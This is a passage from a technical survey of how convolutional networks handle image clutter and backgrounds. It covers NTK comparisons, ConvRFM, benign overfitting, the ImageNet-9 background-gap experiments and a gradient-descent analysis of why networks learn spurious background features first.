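The theorem shows that the number of channels in the NTK must grow with $k$, while the trained network needs only one filter. This is narrower than the general claim that networks outperform kernels. The theorem does not show how quickly the number of channels must grow, and an NTK with many channels might solve the task. It also doesn't cover the infinitely wide NTK, which usually reaches slightly higher accuracy than the finite version, so Karp and colleagues relied on experiments for that case.

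### Tests with photographs on cluttered backgrounds

Karp and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They shrank each photograph to 16 × 16 pixels and placed it on a 32 × 32 background, where it covered a quarter of the image. In three of the four datasets they made, the photograph was at a random position on a picture of plants from ImageNet or on Gaussian noise. In the fourth, a vehicle appeared in a random corner and animals appeared in the other three. They compared a WideResNet, a residual network with many filters per layer, with its finite-width NTK.

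They varied the added pictures from black to their original brightness, and the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise from 0 to 2. The table gives accuracy at the highest level as a percentage of accuracy without added clutter.

| Task | Added clutter | WideResNet | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten CIFAR-10 classes | Plant photographs | 98.97% | 69.75% |
| Four vehicle classes | Animals in the other corners | 97.25% | 76.37% |
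| Animal or vehicle | Plant photographs | 99.79% | 92.81% |
| Animal or vehicle | Gaussian noise | 96.83% | 85.54% |

These figures are the shares of accuracy retained, not the accuracies themselves. In the last row, for example, the WideResNet's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.7% and the NTK's from 89.9% to 76.9%. The rows are also hard to compare. Guessing gives 10% accuracy with ten classes, but always answering "animal" in the two-class task gives 60%, so a classifier reduced to that answer would still retain a large share of its accuracy.

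Neither the position of the photograph nor its small size explains the gap. When the photograph was always in the same corner, Gaussian noise still lowered the NTK's accuracy from 92.0% to 80.0%, while the WideResNet's fell from 94.4% to 92.9%. With 32 × 32 photographs on 64 × 64 backgrounds, the NTK lost 9 percentage points and the WideResNet about 1. Karp and colleagues also kept the plant pictures at full brightness and enlarged the background until the photograph covered a sixteenth of the image. The NTK again lost accuracy, and the WideResNet was almost unaffected.

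A separate experiment tested whether the NTK was too narrow, using handwritten digits on Gaussian noise and a small network with two convolutional layers. The network and its NTK were about equally accurate without noise, but with noise the NTK was less accurate, even when it was 50 to 100 times as wide as the network. The infinitely wide NTK was also less accurate than the network in a test on 20,000 digits. The advantage of trained features in these tasks therefore extends beyond the constant-width case of Theorem 2.

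The training images evidently contained the same kind of clutter as the test images. Karp and colleagues built the clutter into each dataset and trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images) because it might have interacted with the "constructed noise images". The results therefore show that a network can learn to ignore the kind of clutter in its training images, but not that it will ignore a new kind. The original CIFAR photographs also contain some background, which Karp and colleagues left in place.

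It is less certain that thresholding is what protects the WideResNet. Karp and colleagues observed that fewer of its neurons were active per image as it trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, as thresholding would predict. But this could have other causes, and they did not test whether the inactive neurons were the ones that had responded to clutter. The WideResNet was also trained with weight decay, which keeps weights small, while the NTK was not.

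### Giving a kernel the ability to learn features

If the NTK handles clutter poorly because its features are fixed, a kernel method that learns features should do better. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a method and tests it on noisy images. The method uses the *average gradient outer product* (AGOP), a matrix that records which patterns in an image patch affect a model's output.

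For a model $f$ and an image $x$, the gradient $\nabla_{x[p]} f(x)$ lists how much the output changes when each pixel in patch $p$ changes slightly. Multiplying this list by its own transpose gives a square matrix with one entry for each pair of pixels. The AGOP adds up these matrices over all patches and averages the result over $n$ training images:

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \sum_{p} \nabla_{x[p]} f(x) \, \nabla_{x[p]} f(x)^{\top}$$

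Multiplying a patch by $M$ strengthens the patterns that affect the output and weakens those that do not.

The signal-and-noise model shows why this could help. The linear rule with filter $w^\star$ has gradient $w^\star$ at every patch, so $M$ is proportional to $w^\star w^{\star\top}$. With $\sigma^2 = 1/d$, a noise patch has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d} = 1$, the same as the signal patch, so length does not distinguish them. After multiplication by $M$, only the part of each patch along $w^\star$ remains. In the example with $k = 10{,}000$, this makes the signal patch about eleven times as long as a typical noise patch, and a later nonlinear step can use this difference. Although the linear rule gets 46% of images wrong, its gradients still contain the pattern needed to separate signal from noise.

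Beaglehole and colleagues propose that ordinary training does something similar in every convolutional layer. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are a layer's filters, $W^\top W$ shows which patterns the filters amplify. They hypothesize that after training, $W^\top W$ is proportional to the AGOP for patches of that layer's input. In every layer of AlexNet and VGG13, two networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation between the two matrices was above 0.9. The mathematical proof covers only one step of gradient descent from weights of zero.

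The resulting algorithm, ConvRFM, starts by fitting a convolutional NTK to the training images. It computes $M$ from the fitted model and changes the kernel so that it compares two patches $u$ and $v$ by $u^\top M v$ instead of $u^\top v$. It then refits the kernel and repeats the process. Deep ConvRFM adds layers by drawing random filters that favour the patterns in $M$, applying them and a nonlinear function to the images, and running the whole procedure again on the output. Neither version trains a neural network.

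On handwritten digits in Gaussian noise, ConvRFM, Deep ConvRFM and a trained convolutional network were all far more accurate than the plain NTK when the noise was strong. Deep ConvRFM was up to 5% better than ConvRFM. Comparing ConvRFM with the NTK gives stronger evidence that feature learning matters than comparing a network with its NTK, because the two kernel methods differ mainly in whether they can adapt their features.

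On ordinary datasets, the benefit varied:

| Dataset | NTK | ConvRFM | Deep ConvRFM | Network with three convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 81.38% | 85.02% | 87.28% | 84.48% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 91.76% | 93.02% | 93.02% | 93.35% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 86.01% | 86.73% | 87.60% | 88.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.74% | 67.97% | 67.97% | 64.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.64% | 37.64% | 37.64% | 29.78% |

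Learned features helped most on house numbers, where parts of neighbouring digits often appear at the edges of the image. They made almost no difference on the two CIFAR datasets, where the plain NTK was more accurate than the small network. Fixed features evidently don't reduce accuracy in every image task. However, the network had only three convolutional layers, and much larger networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

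### Learning the signal or memorising the clutter

Karp and colleagues trained their network on new images at every step, so it could not memorise any. Real training sets are finite. A network needs enough images to find the signal, and if it has too few, it may fit them by memorising their clutter.

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, studied how many images different networks need to learn a task. They used almost the same model, with $k$ patches of $d$ numbers each, but also added noise to the signal patch. All the networks had soft thresholds. A convolutional network can learn the task with a number of images proportional to $k + d$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the strength of the noise. A locally connected network, which processes one patch at a time but has a separate filter for each position, needs at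 least on the order of $kd$ images, and a fully connected network needs at least on the order of $k^2 d$.

With 100 patches of 100 numbers, these expressions come to 200, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Their ratios show how much the network's design can matter, although they are not actual image counts because the constants are unknown. The locally connected network must relearn the same signal at every position, and the fully connected one must also learn which pixels belong together. This supports the earlier explanation of why convolutional networks made fewer errors than fully connected ones on digits with cluttered backgrounds.

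The proof for the convolutional network needs only two training steps. The first aligns the filter weakly with the signal, which is enough for the threshold to remove most of the noise patches. The second step then computes a much better filter from the patches that remain. The threshold therefore helps the network learn the signal as well as recognise it later.

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows when a network memorises clutter instead of ignoring it. Each of the $n$ training images has one signal patch, $y\mu$, and one patch of random noise, $\xi$. The noise is different in every image, so a network can fit all the labels either by learning $\mu$ or by memorising the $n$ noise patches. Both give almost no training loss, but memorised noise doesn't help the network classify new images.

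The outcome depends on which the network learns first. The activation function in this model is $\max(0, z)^q$ with $q > 2$, so patterns to which a filter already responds grow faster. The time that the network needs to learn the signal is proportional to $1/\|\mu\|^q$, where $\|\mu\|$ is the length of the signal patch. The time to memorise the noise is proportional to $n/\|\xi\|^q$. The factor $n$ appears because every image contributes to learning the signal, while only one image contributes to memorising each noise patch. Once the network fits the training images, the loss is close to zero and little further learning takes place. The network therefore learns the signal if

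$$n \cdot \left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\xi\|}\right)^q$$

is large enough, and memorises the noise if this number is small enough. Cao and colleagues proved that the change is sharp. On one side of a narrow band, training reaches a point where the training loss and the test loss are both close to zero. On the other side, it reaches a point where the training loss is close to zero but the test loss is still above a fixed level.

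Take $q = 3$. The expression equals 1 at $n = 8$ images if the noise patch is twice as long as the signal patch, and at $n = 1{,}000$ if it is ten times as long. Constants and logarithmic factors would change these numbers, but they illustrate how quickly the need for data grows as the object becomes fainter compared with its surroundings. The theorem also assumes that the number of values in each patch is at least on the order of $n^4$ for $q = 3$. For 1,000 images that is $10^{12}$, far more than any real image has, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the exact point at which it sets in.

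The noise in this model is always at right angles to the signal, so a network with the ideal filter would not respond to it at all, and there would be no weak responses to add up. Cao and colleagues thus isolate one of two problems that a real network has to cope with, the danger of memorising clutter during training. Karp and colleagues isolate the other, which is the interference that clutter causes in a new image.

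*Benign overfitting* means that a network fits its training images almost perfectly and still does well on new ones. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to the ordinary ReLU and to training sets with some wrong labels. A network can fit a wrongly labelled image only by memorising something specific to it, but its error on new images can still stay close to the share of wrong labels. A sharp boundary again separates harmless from harmful memorisation.

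A threshold can also make memorisation easier. If a filter matches one unusual patch and its threshold is high enough, it responds to nothing else in the training set. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, proved that a two-layer convolutional network can fit every training label this way if its filters can isolate individual patches. The solution can also be stable, meaning that gradient descent with a given learning rate would not move away from it.

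In a more favourable case, they proved that stable solutions must work on new images. If the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and the patches are small, the gap between training and test error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/6}$. This guarantee is weak, since halving the gap would take about 64 times as many images, but comparable guarantees for fully connected networks become meaningless on such data. Small patches from different images have much in common, so a filter that responds to one usually responds to many others. Liang and colleagues found that patches of CIFAR-10 photographs are similarly hard for a filter to single out. Rare and striking clutter may be an exception, because a filter can respond to it without responding to much else in the training set.

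## How much do trained networks rely on the natural backgrounds of photographs?

The background of an ordinary photograph usually carries some information about the label, because fish appear in water or in people's hands and insects sit on leaves. To find out how much, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, trained a network on ImageNet photographs with the objects removed. Many ImageNet photographs come with a *bounding box*, a rectangle drawn around the labelled object. Zhu and colleagues painted everything inside the boxes black and discarded training images in which less than half of the picture remained, which left 289,031. They kept all 50,000 test images.

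AlexNet, an early convolutional network, classified the missing object correctly in 14.4% of the test images, and the correct label was among its top five predictions in 29.6%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% and 0.5%. An AlexNet trained and tested on the unedited photographs had 58.2% accuracy.

The 14.4% measures how much information a network can extract from backgrounds when it has nothing else to learn from, not how much an ordinary network uses. The AlexNet trained on unedited photographs had only 3.8% accuracy on the blacked-out images, although this may understate its use of backgrounds because it had never encountered large black rectangles. The 14.4% may also partly reflect the shapes of the rectangles, since a long, low one is more likely to have covered a train than a bottle.

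Zhu and colleagues also merged the 1,000 classes into 127 and compared the networks with people. With only the background visible, the network had 41.7% accuracy and the volunteers had 18.4%. With only the object visible, the network had 75.3% and the volunteers had 81.3%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that networks rely more on context than people do. But practice may explain much of the difference, because the network had trained on hundreds of thousands of images without objects, whereas the volunteers only had to know the classes.

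### How ImageNet-9 separates objects from backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built test images to study how a normally trained network uses the background. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, merges 370 ImageNet classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They merged the classes because the narrower original ones had too few images with bounding boxes. Each of the nine classes has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

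Xiao and colleagues used only images with exactly one bounding box. They cut out the object with GrabCut, an algorithm that starts from the box and searches for the outline that best separates the object from its surroundings. They then checked the test images by hand and removed those in which the cut-out missed the object or kept much of the background.

The hole left by each removed object was filled by tiling the largest rectangular strip of the image outside the object's bounding box. A neural network could have filled the hole more realistically, but it might have learned to fill gaps on flowers with insects, which would have revealed the label.

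These steps produced seven edited versions of the images:

| Version | Object | Background | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | Object and background |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | Background and shape of the box |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with tiles | Unchanged | Background, with fainter traces of the box |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | Background and outline of the object |
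| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | Object |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From an image of the same class | Object and a background that agrees with it |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class | Object only |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in a fixed order | Object and a background that always points to another class |

### The background gap

Comparing accuracy on the original images with accuracy on Mixed-Rand would measure the damage from editing as well as reliance on backgrounds. Cutting out an object leaves rough edges and sometimes a thin rim of the old background. Editing can also leave traces of the object's size, which helps to predict its class. A network trained on Only-FG, where every background is black, had about 23% accuracy on the background-only test images, more than twice the 11% expected by chance. Xiao and colleagues attribute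 this to the size of the box around the object.

They therefore define the *background gap* as

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

Both versions contain the same foregrounds and have gone through the same editing, so these side effects largely cancel. The versions differ in whether the new background's class matches the object's.

A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had an accuracy of 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. The background gap is the difference between the last two, 6.0 percentage points. The total drop from the original images to Mixed-Rand is 19.9 points, but 13.9 of those are already lost on Mixed-Same, where the object is placed on a different background from the same class.

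Some of those 13.9 points may still reflect reliance on the background. The nine classes are broad, so Mixed-Same can place an albatross on the dry plain from a photograph of an ostrich. The background gap does not include any accuracy lost because the new scenery suits an albatross less well. The gap is also slightly smaller than the difference in accuracy between matching and mismatched backgrounds. If Mixed-Rand draws evenly from all nine classes, one image in nine gets a matching background by chance, and the difference is 9/8 of the gap, or about 6.8 points for the ResNet-50.

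The choice of baseline can affect which network looks better. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a paper on learning from images and their captions, compares methods by how much accuracy their networks lose between the original images and Mixed-Rand. Its own network lost 17.2 points, and one trained with a rival method, SigLIP, lost 18.1. But the SigLIP network also lost more on Mixed-Same, 7.0 points compared with 6.0. The background gap is therefore 11.1 points for SigLIP and 11.3 for LeVLJEPA, so LeVLJEPA has no advantage on that measure.

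### Accuracy with matching, random and missing objects

Xiao and colleagues tested networks trained on all of ImageNet and others trained only on the nine classes. They trained the nine-class networks on a set that includes images without bounding boxes and is about four times the size of ImageNet-9. The last column gives accuracy on Only-BG-T, where the object is missing.

| Network | Training classes | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Background only |
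|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 15.7% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 1,000 | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 20.7% |
| DPN-92 | 1,000 | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 20.6% |
| AlexNet | 9 | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 | 41.5% |
| ShuffleNet | 9 | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 9 | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 43.6% |
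| Wide ResNet-50 | 9 | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 | 45.1% |
| VGG16 | 9 | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 | 45.7% |

The gaps are 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes, a difference that Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain. With 4,050 test images, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so differences of about a point between two gaps may be due to chance.

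A network can have a larger gap without doing worse when the background is uninformative. The two ResNet-50s had nearly the same accuracy on Mixed-Rand, 76.3% and 75.6%. The network trained on nine classes has the larger gap because it did 7.6 points better on Mixed-Same, where the background agrees with the object.

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on the three background-only versions, as Zhu and colleagues had done with AlexNet. On unedited photographs, these networks had 42% to 49% accuracy, about four times the 11% expected by chance. On test images edited like their training images, their accuracy was 50% with tiles, 54% with black rectangles and 71% with black silhouettes. A silhouette shows the object's outline, so the last figure does not measure the effect of scenery alone.

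Networks also learn to use backgrounds when trained on ordinary photographs. A network trained on the unedited ImageNet-9 images had 40.5% accuracy on the background-only images of Only-BG-T, compared with 50.3% for a network trained on Only-BG-T itself. The object was always present in the unedited training images, so nothing forced the first network to learn from backgrounds.

The ImageNet-trained networks had only 12% to 21% accuracy on the same test. These figures may partly depend on how the researchers convert 1,000 classes into nine. A network that labels an empty beach "seashore" is correct, but "seashore" is not in any of the nine classes. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), which tested 24 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-9, adds up the probabilities of all the original classes within each broad class. Using only the most probable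 of the 1,000 classes could give a different accuracy for the same network.

Some recent networks have much smaller gaps. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports a gap of 2.4 points for a network that itself finds the relevant parts of an image and masks out the rest.

### Images that need their background

The background gap is an average over all test images. To see how many individual images depend on their background, Xiao and colleagues compared a network's predictions on each original image, its Mixed-Rand version (a stand-in for the foreground alone) and its Only-BG-T version (the background alone). They counted an image as requiring its background if the network classified the original correctly but the Mixed-Rand version incorrectly, which happened for about 35% of images. The background alone was enough for a correct answer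 in some of these images, and the network needed both object and background in the rest.

The 35% probably overestimates the share of objects the network can't recognise without help from the background. A Mixed-Rand image adds scenery that may suggest another class, and the object has been through the editing process. The figure also comes from networks trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 set. One such network had 86.0% accuracy on the original images, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. It lost 32 points between the original images and Mixed-Rand, but 12 of those were already lost on Mixed-Same, so the class of the background accounts for about 20.

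Natural backgrounds seldom caused errors in the unedited photographs. In just 3% of images, the network recognised the object on a random background but gave the original image the same wrong label it gave the background alone. Backgrounds therefore raise accuracy on an ordinary test far more often than they lower it.

### Backgrounds chosen to cause errors

A random background is a mild test because many backgrounds are not strongly associated with any class. Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds from other classes that would mislead the network. For 87.5% of foregrounds, they found at least one that made the network predict the background's class.

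The 87.5% figure describes the worst result for each foreground across many backgrounds. If each background had an independent 1% chance of causing an error, at least one of 200 would do so for 87% of foregrounds. Real backgrounds vary much more in their effect. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect foregrounds as insects, while most insect backgrounds did so far less often. Few foregrounds are classified correctly on every background, but this does not mean that the network fails on most changed backgrounds. On Mixed-Rand, the networks trained on the larger nine-class set were right 54% to 78% of the time.

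Searching separately for each foreground and each network also makes networks hard to compare, because each one gets a different test. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, looked for a single test that would be difficult for many networks. Li took eight kinds of object, such as cars and cats, and eight kinds of background, such as grass and sea, and assigned each object a different background. Li used twenty classifiers to find the assignment with the lowest accuracy, then tested it on other classifiers with new photographs.

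The classifiers' average accuracy was 50.3% with random background assignments and 43.7% with the hardest assignment, a loss of 6.6 points. To check that pasting itself did not cause the loss, Li also pasted each object back onto its own photograph. The averages include only the 14 of 20 classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by no more than eight in 800 in this test. The difficulty of a background therefore depends partly on the images and not just on a weakness of one network.

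Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea had the largest effects. When airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea were all excluded, the loss was only 3.0 points. The sea appears in 2% of the source collection's truck photographs, so a network may have learned to associate it with other things. But 37% of the airplane photographs include a building. Unless ImageNet is very different in this respect, an unfamiliar pairing is unlikely to explain why buildings interfered most with recognizing airplanes. The buildings' many edges and repeated patterns may instead compete with the object, as clutter does.

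### Why better networks use backgrounds more and suffer from them less

Among the ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have higher accuracy on every edited version, including the background-only images. The better networks therefore tended to extract more information from scenery, yet their background gaps tended to be smaller. MobileNet-v3 had 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 15.7% on backgrounds alone, and a background gap of 13.6 points. For DPN-92, the figures were 80.0%, 20.6%, and 7.8 points. There were exceptions, such as EfficientNet-b0, which was more accurate than MobileNet-v3 on ImageNet but less accurate on backgrounds alone.

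These two findings are compatible because the class score adds up evidence from the object and the background. Suppose that a weak network gets 3 units of evidence from a typical object and 2 from a typical background, while a strong one gets 8 and 3. When the object is missing, the strong network still has 3 units of evidence for the correct class, and the weak one has 2. When the background points to the wrong class, the object evidence exceeds the background evidence by 1 unit in the weak network and by 5 in the strong one. A network can therefore get better at recognising backgrounds and still make fewer errors when the background is misleading, provided that its recognition of objects improves faster.

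Results on the edited images fit this explanation. As ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy on Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next rose faster than accuracy on backgrounds alone. Li found a similar pattern with different images and classifiers. The classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy generally lost the most accuracy on the hardest assignment.

### Accuracy and the distance between object and background

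ImageNet-9 sorts backgrounds into matching and mismatched, though mismatches vary in degree. A duck is much more out of place on a background from a photograph of a television than on one from a photograph of a goose. Bersch and colleagues built ImageNet-OOC1k to measure accuracy as this mismatch grows.

They measure the distance between two classes by comparing the weights that classifiers use for them. In the last layer of a network, each class $i$ has a list of weights $u_i$. For classes $i$ and $j$, the distance is

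$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\| \, \|u_j\|}$$

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Classes that depend on similar features are therefore close together. The nearest neighbours of "hen" are other birds, and those of "coral reef" are sea creatures. Bersch and colleagues computed these distances for ten networks, five convolutional and five vision transformers, then put the distances on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked all the other classes by their distance from the class of the object originally there.

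In a simple case, this distance directly affects the score. Suppose all the weight lists have length 1 and a background from class $b$ adds $\beta u_b$ to the representation, where $\beta$ is the strength of its effect. It then adds $\beta$ to the score of $b$ and $\beta(1 - D_{bc})$ to the score of the pasted object's class $c$. The background therefore favours $b$ over $c$ by $\beta D_{bc}$, which grows with the distance. Real backgrounds don't fit this case exactly, but because of how the measure works, we should expect accuracy to fall somewhat with distance.

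For the main test, Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from 260 photographs and pasted in objects from 918 classes to make 953,862 images. Each pasted object appeared at a random position and covered up to half of the picture's width or height. They tested 35 pretrained networks. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the 25 farthest ranks than on the 25 nearest, depending on the network, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

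Careless pasting does not fully explain the loss, which remained when Bersch and colleagues accounted for the size and position of the objects and, in a smaller sample, for sharp changes of brightness and colour at their edges. After they also allowed for some cut-outs and backgrounds being harder than others, the average loss was 9.9 points. About a third of the original loss therefore seems to come from differences between the images at each distance rather than the distance itself.

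The result depends on how distance is measured. Bersch and colleagues repeated the analysis with class weights trained on top of three other networks, and accuracy again fell, by 8 to 12 points. But accuracy first fell and then rose when they measured distance by the classes' positions in a dictionary-like hierarchy, or by comparing the images of two classes directly. Similarity in the features that separate classes predicts the loss, and this similarity need not match a person's idea of how related two things are.

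#### The convolutional networks

Seventeen of the 35 networks are convolutional, and accuracy fell with distance in all of them. The loss was 17.2 points, larger than average, in six ResNets and EfficientNets that had not contributed to the distance measure. It averaged 13.3 points in 21 networks from other families, eight of them convolutional. This is only weak evidence that ResNets and EfficientNets depend more on backgrounds, because four of the ten networks that contributed to the distance measure came from these two families, and the measure may fit them better.

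The measured drop in accuracy can depend heavily on which network's weights define the distance. ResNet-101's accuracy fell by 24.3 points when its own weights defined the distance, but by an average of 10.9 points when the weights came from the other nine networks. ResNet-101's weights also produced an average loss of 20.5 points in the other 34 networks, so its larger drop is not evidence that it is unusually sensitive to the distance its own weights define.

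Bersch and colleagues also tested networks on the backgrounds without any object. Six representative networks, including a ResNet-50 and an EfficientNet-B3, named the missing object correctly in 13.3% of images on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one, nearly nine times the share expected by chance. Of all 35 networks, the ConvNeXts, a newer convolutional family, were among the most accurate on backgrounds alone, while older convolutional networks did worse.

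Bersch and colleagues removed the objects with a neural network that fills holes with plausible scenery, the kind of tool that Xiao and colleagues had avoided. The filled areas may contain hints about the missing objects, which would have raised the 13.3% figure. Obvious remains of the objects are unlikely, because a person chose the area to remove and inspected each result.

The networks still got most of their evidence from the object. They lost 12 to 16 points of accuracy on black, white or noise backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues examined where the evidence is lost inside a network, but only in vision transformers.

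#### Backgrounds with the opposite effect

Accuracy falls with distance on average, but for some backgrounds it tends to rise. For each of the 260 backgrounds, Bersch and colleagues computed a rank correlation between distance and accuracy, using five networks and 20 steps of distance. A correlation of −1 means that accuracy falls at every step, and +1 that it rises at every step. The median was −0.49, but 76 backgrounds had positive correlations, 25 of them above 0.5. If distance had no effect, chance would produce only about three that high.

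Most of the backgrounds with a strong negative correlation were natural scenes. Positive correlations were more common in settings such as rooms, roads and yards. Every background received objects from the same 918 classes, so the choice of objects does not explain the difference. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, while a room can plausibly contain almost anything. They have not tested this, and weak expectations alone would produce no correlation, so the positive correlations would need a further explanation.

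## Why does training pick up a background that predicts the label?

In the Waterbirds dataset, the bird determines the label of every training image, while the background matches the label in only 95% of them. A network that used only the bird could therefore fit the training set better than one that used only the background, but standard training produces networks that rely on both. The main explanation is that gradient descent strengthens every pattern that reduces the loss. If the background is easier to learn than the bird, learning it can remove most of the loss before the network has learned much about birds.

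### How a small lead becomes dominance

Deng and colleagues worked this out for their patch model, in which the core patch is $\beta_c\,y\,v_c$, the background patch is $\beta_s\,a\,v_s$, and $a$ agrees with the label $y$ in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training images. Their two-layer convolutional network applies its filters $w_j$ to every patch $x_p$, cubes the responses and adds them up:

$$f(x; W) = \sum_j \sum_p \langle w_j, x_p \rangle^3$$

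The cube replaces the ReLU and keeps the algebra short. Take one filter $w$, and let $c = \langle w, v_c \rangle$ and $s = \langle w, v_s \rangle$ be its alignments with the core pattern and the background pattern. Its cubed response to the core patch is $\beta_c^3\, y\, c^3$, because $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and cubing leaves it unchanged. The background patch adds $\beta_s^3\, a\, s^3$. Multiplying a network's output by the label gives the *margin*, which is positive when the answer is right. Apart from noise, this filter adds the following amount to the margin:

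$$\beta_c^3\, c^3 + (y a)\, \beta_s^3\, s^3$$

A larger $c$ raises the margin of every image. The product $ya$ is $+1$ in the majority groups and $-1$ in the minority groups, so a larger $s$ raises the margin for the majority and lowers it for the minority.

Gradient descent gives each image a weight $g_i = 1/(1 + e^{\text{margin}_i})$. The weight is about 1/2 in an untrained network, whose outputs are close to zero, and it falls towards zero as the network becomes confident of the right answer. With learning rate $\eta$ and $N$ images, one step changes the alignments by

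$$\Delta c = 3\eta\, \beta_c^3\, c^2 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} g_i, \qquad \Delta s = 3\eta\, \beta_s^3\, s^2 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{majority}} g_i - \sum_{\text{minority}} g_i\Big)$$

Early in training all the weights are near 1/2, which leaves

$$\Delta c \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\eta\, \beta_c^3\, c^2, \qquad \Delta s \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\eta\, \beta_s^3\, (2\alpha - 1)\, s^2$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the majority's share of the images minus the minority's. It also explains why training affects clutter differently from a background that predicts the label. Clutter agrees with the label half the time, so $\alpha = 1/2$, the two sums cancel, and nothing drives the alignment to grow. A threshold can then remove the weak responses that clutter still produces.

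Each alignment grows in proportion to its own square, so a small difference in rate can produce a large difference in alignment. Both rules have the form $\Delta x = \eta A x^2$. If the steps are small, $1/x$ falls by about $\eta A$ per step. Suppose both alignments start at 0.01, where $1/x$ is 100, and the background's rate $A$ is 10% higher. By the time the background's alignment reaches 1, its reciprocal has fallen by 99. The core feature's reciprocal has fallen by only 90, to 10, so its alignment is 0.1, a tenth of the background's. If each alignment grew in proportion to itself instead, the same difference in rate would leave the background's alignment only 1.5 times as large as the core feature's.

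Deng and colleagues bounded both rates for the whole early period, including the steps in which the weights $g_i$ begin to differ. The network learns the spurious feature first if the lowest possible rate for the background exceeds the highest possible rate for the core feature:

$$\beta_s^3\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c^3$$

If $\beta_c = 1$ and $\beta_s = 1.5$, the left side at $\alpha = 0.95$ is $3.375 \times 0.9 = 3.04$, so the condition holds and the network learns the background first. In the calculation with reciprocals, the core feature's alignment has risen only from 0.01 to 0.015 by the time the background's reaches 1. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the left side is 0.675, so the condition fails.

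The network learns the core feature first if $\beta_c > \beta_s$, even when the majority groups are much larger. With a core strength of 1 and a background strength of 1.5, this condition fails as well, so neither result applies at $\alpha = 0.6$. The formulas for the first steps give the core feature a higher rate at this $\alpha$, 1 compared with 0.675, so the network probably learns it first. The rates are equal at an $\alpha$ of about 0.65. At the 95% agreement found in Waterbirds, a background needs to be only about 4% stronger than the core feature to satisfy the first condition.

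When the network learns the background first, the filters' alignment with the core pattern is still close to its random starting value at the end of the early period. The network then predicts the label from the background on almost every image, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The theorem covers a narrower case than the condition, because it assumes that $\beta_c^3$ shrinks to zero as the number of values in a patch grows. The example with $\beta_c = 1$ illustrates the condition, but the theorem does not cover it.

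Deng and colleagues also trained such a network on 10,000 artificial images with $\alpha = 0.98$, $\beta_c = 0.2$ and $\beta_s = 1$. At convergence, its average accuracy was 97.7%, but its worst-group accuracy was 0%. When they exchanged the two strengths, the network learned the core feature. The network learned the stronger feature in both cases, as predicted, but the background's early growth rate in the first case was about 120 times the core feature's, so these results provide little evidence about features of similar strength.

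### When the object is harder to describe than the background

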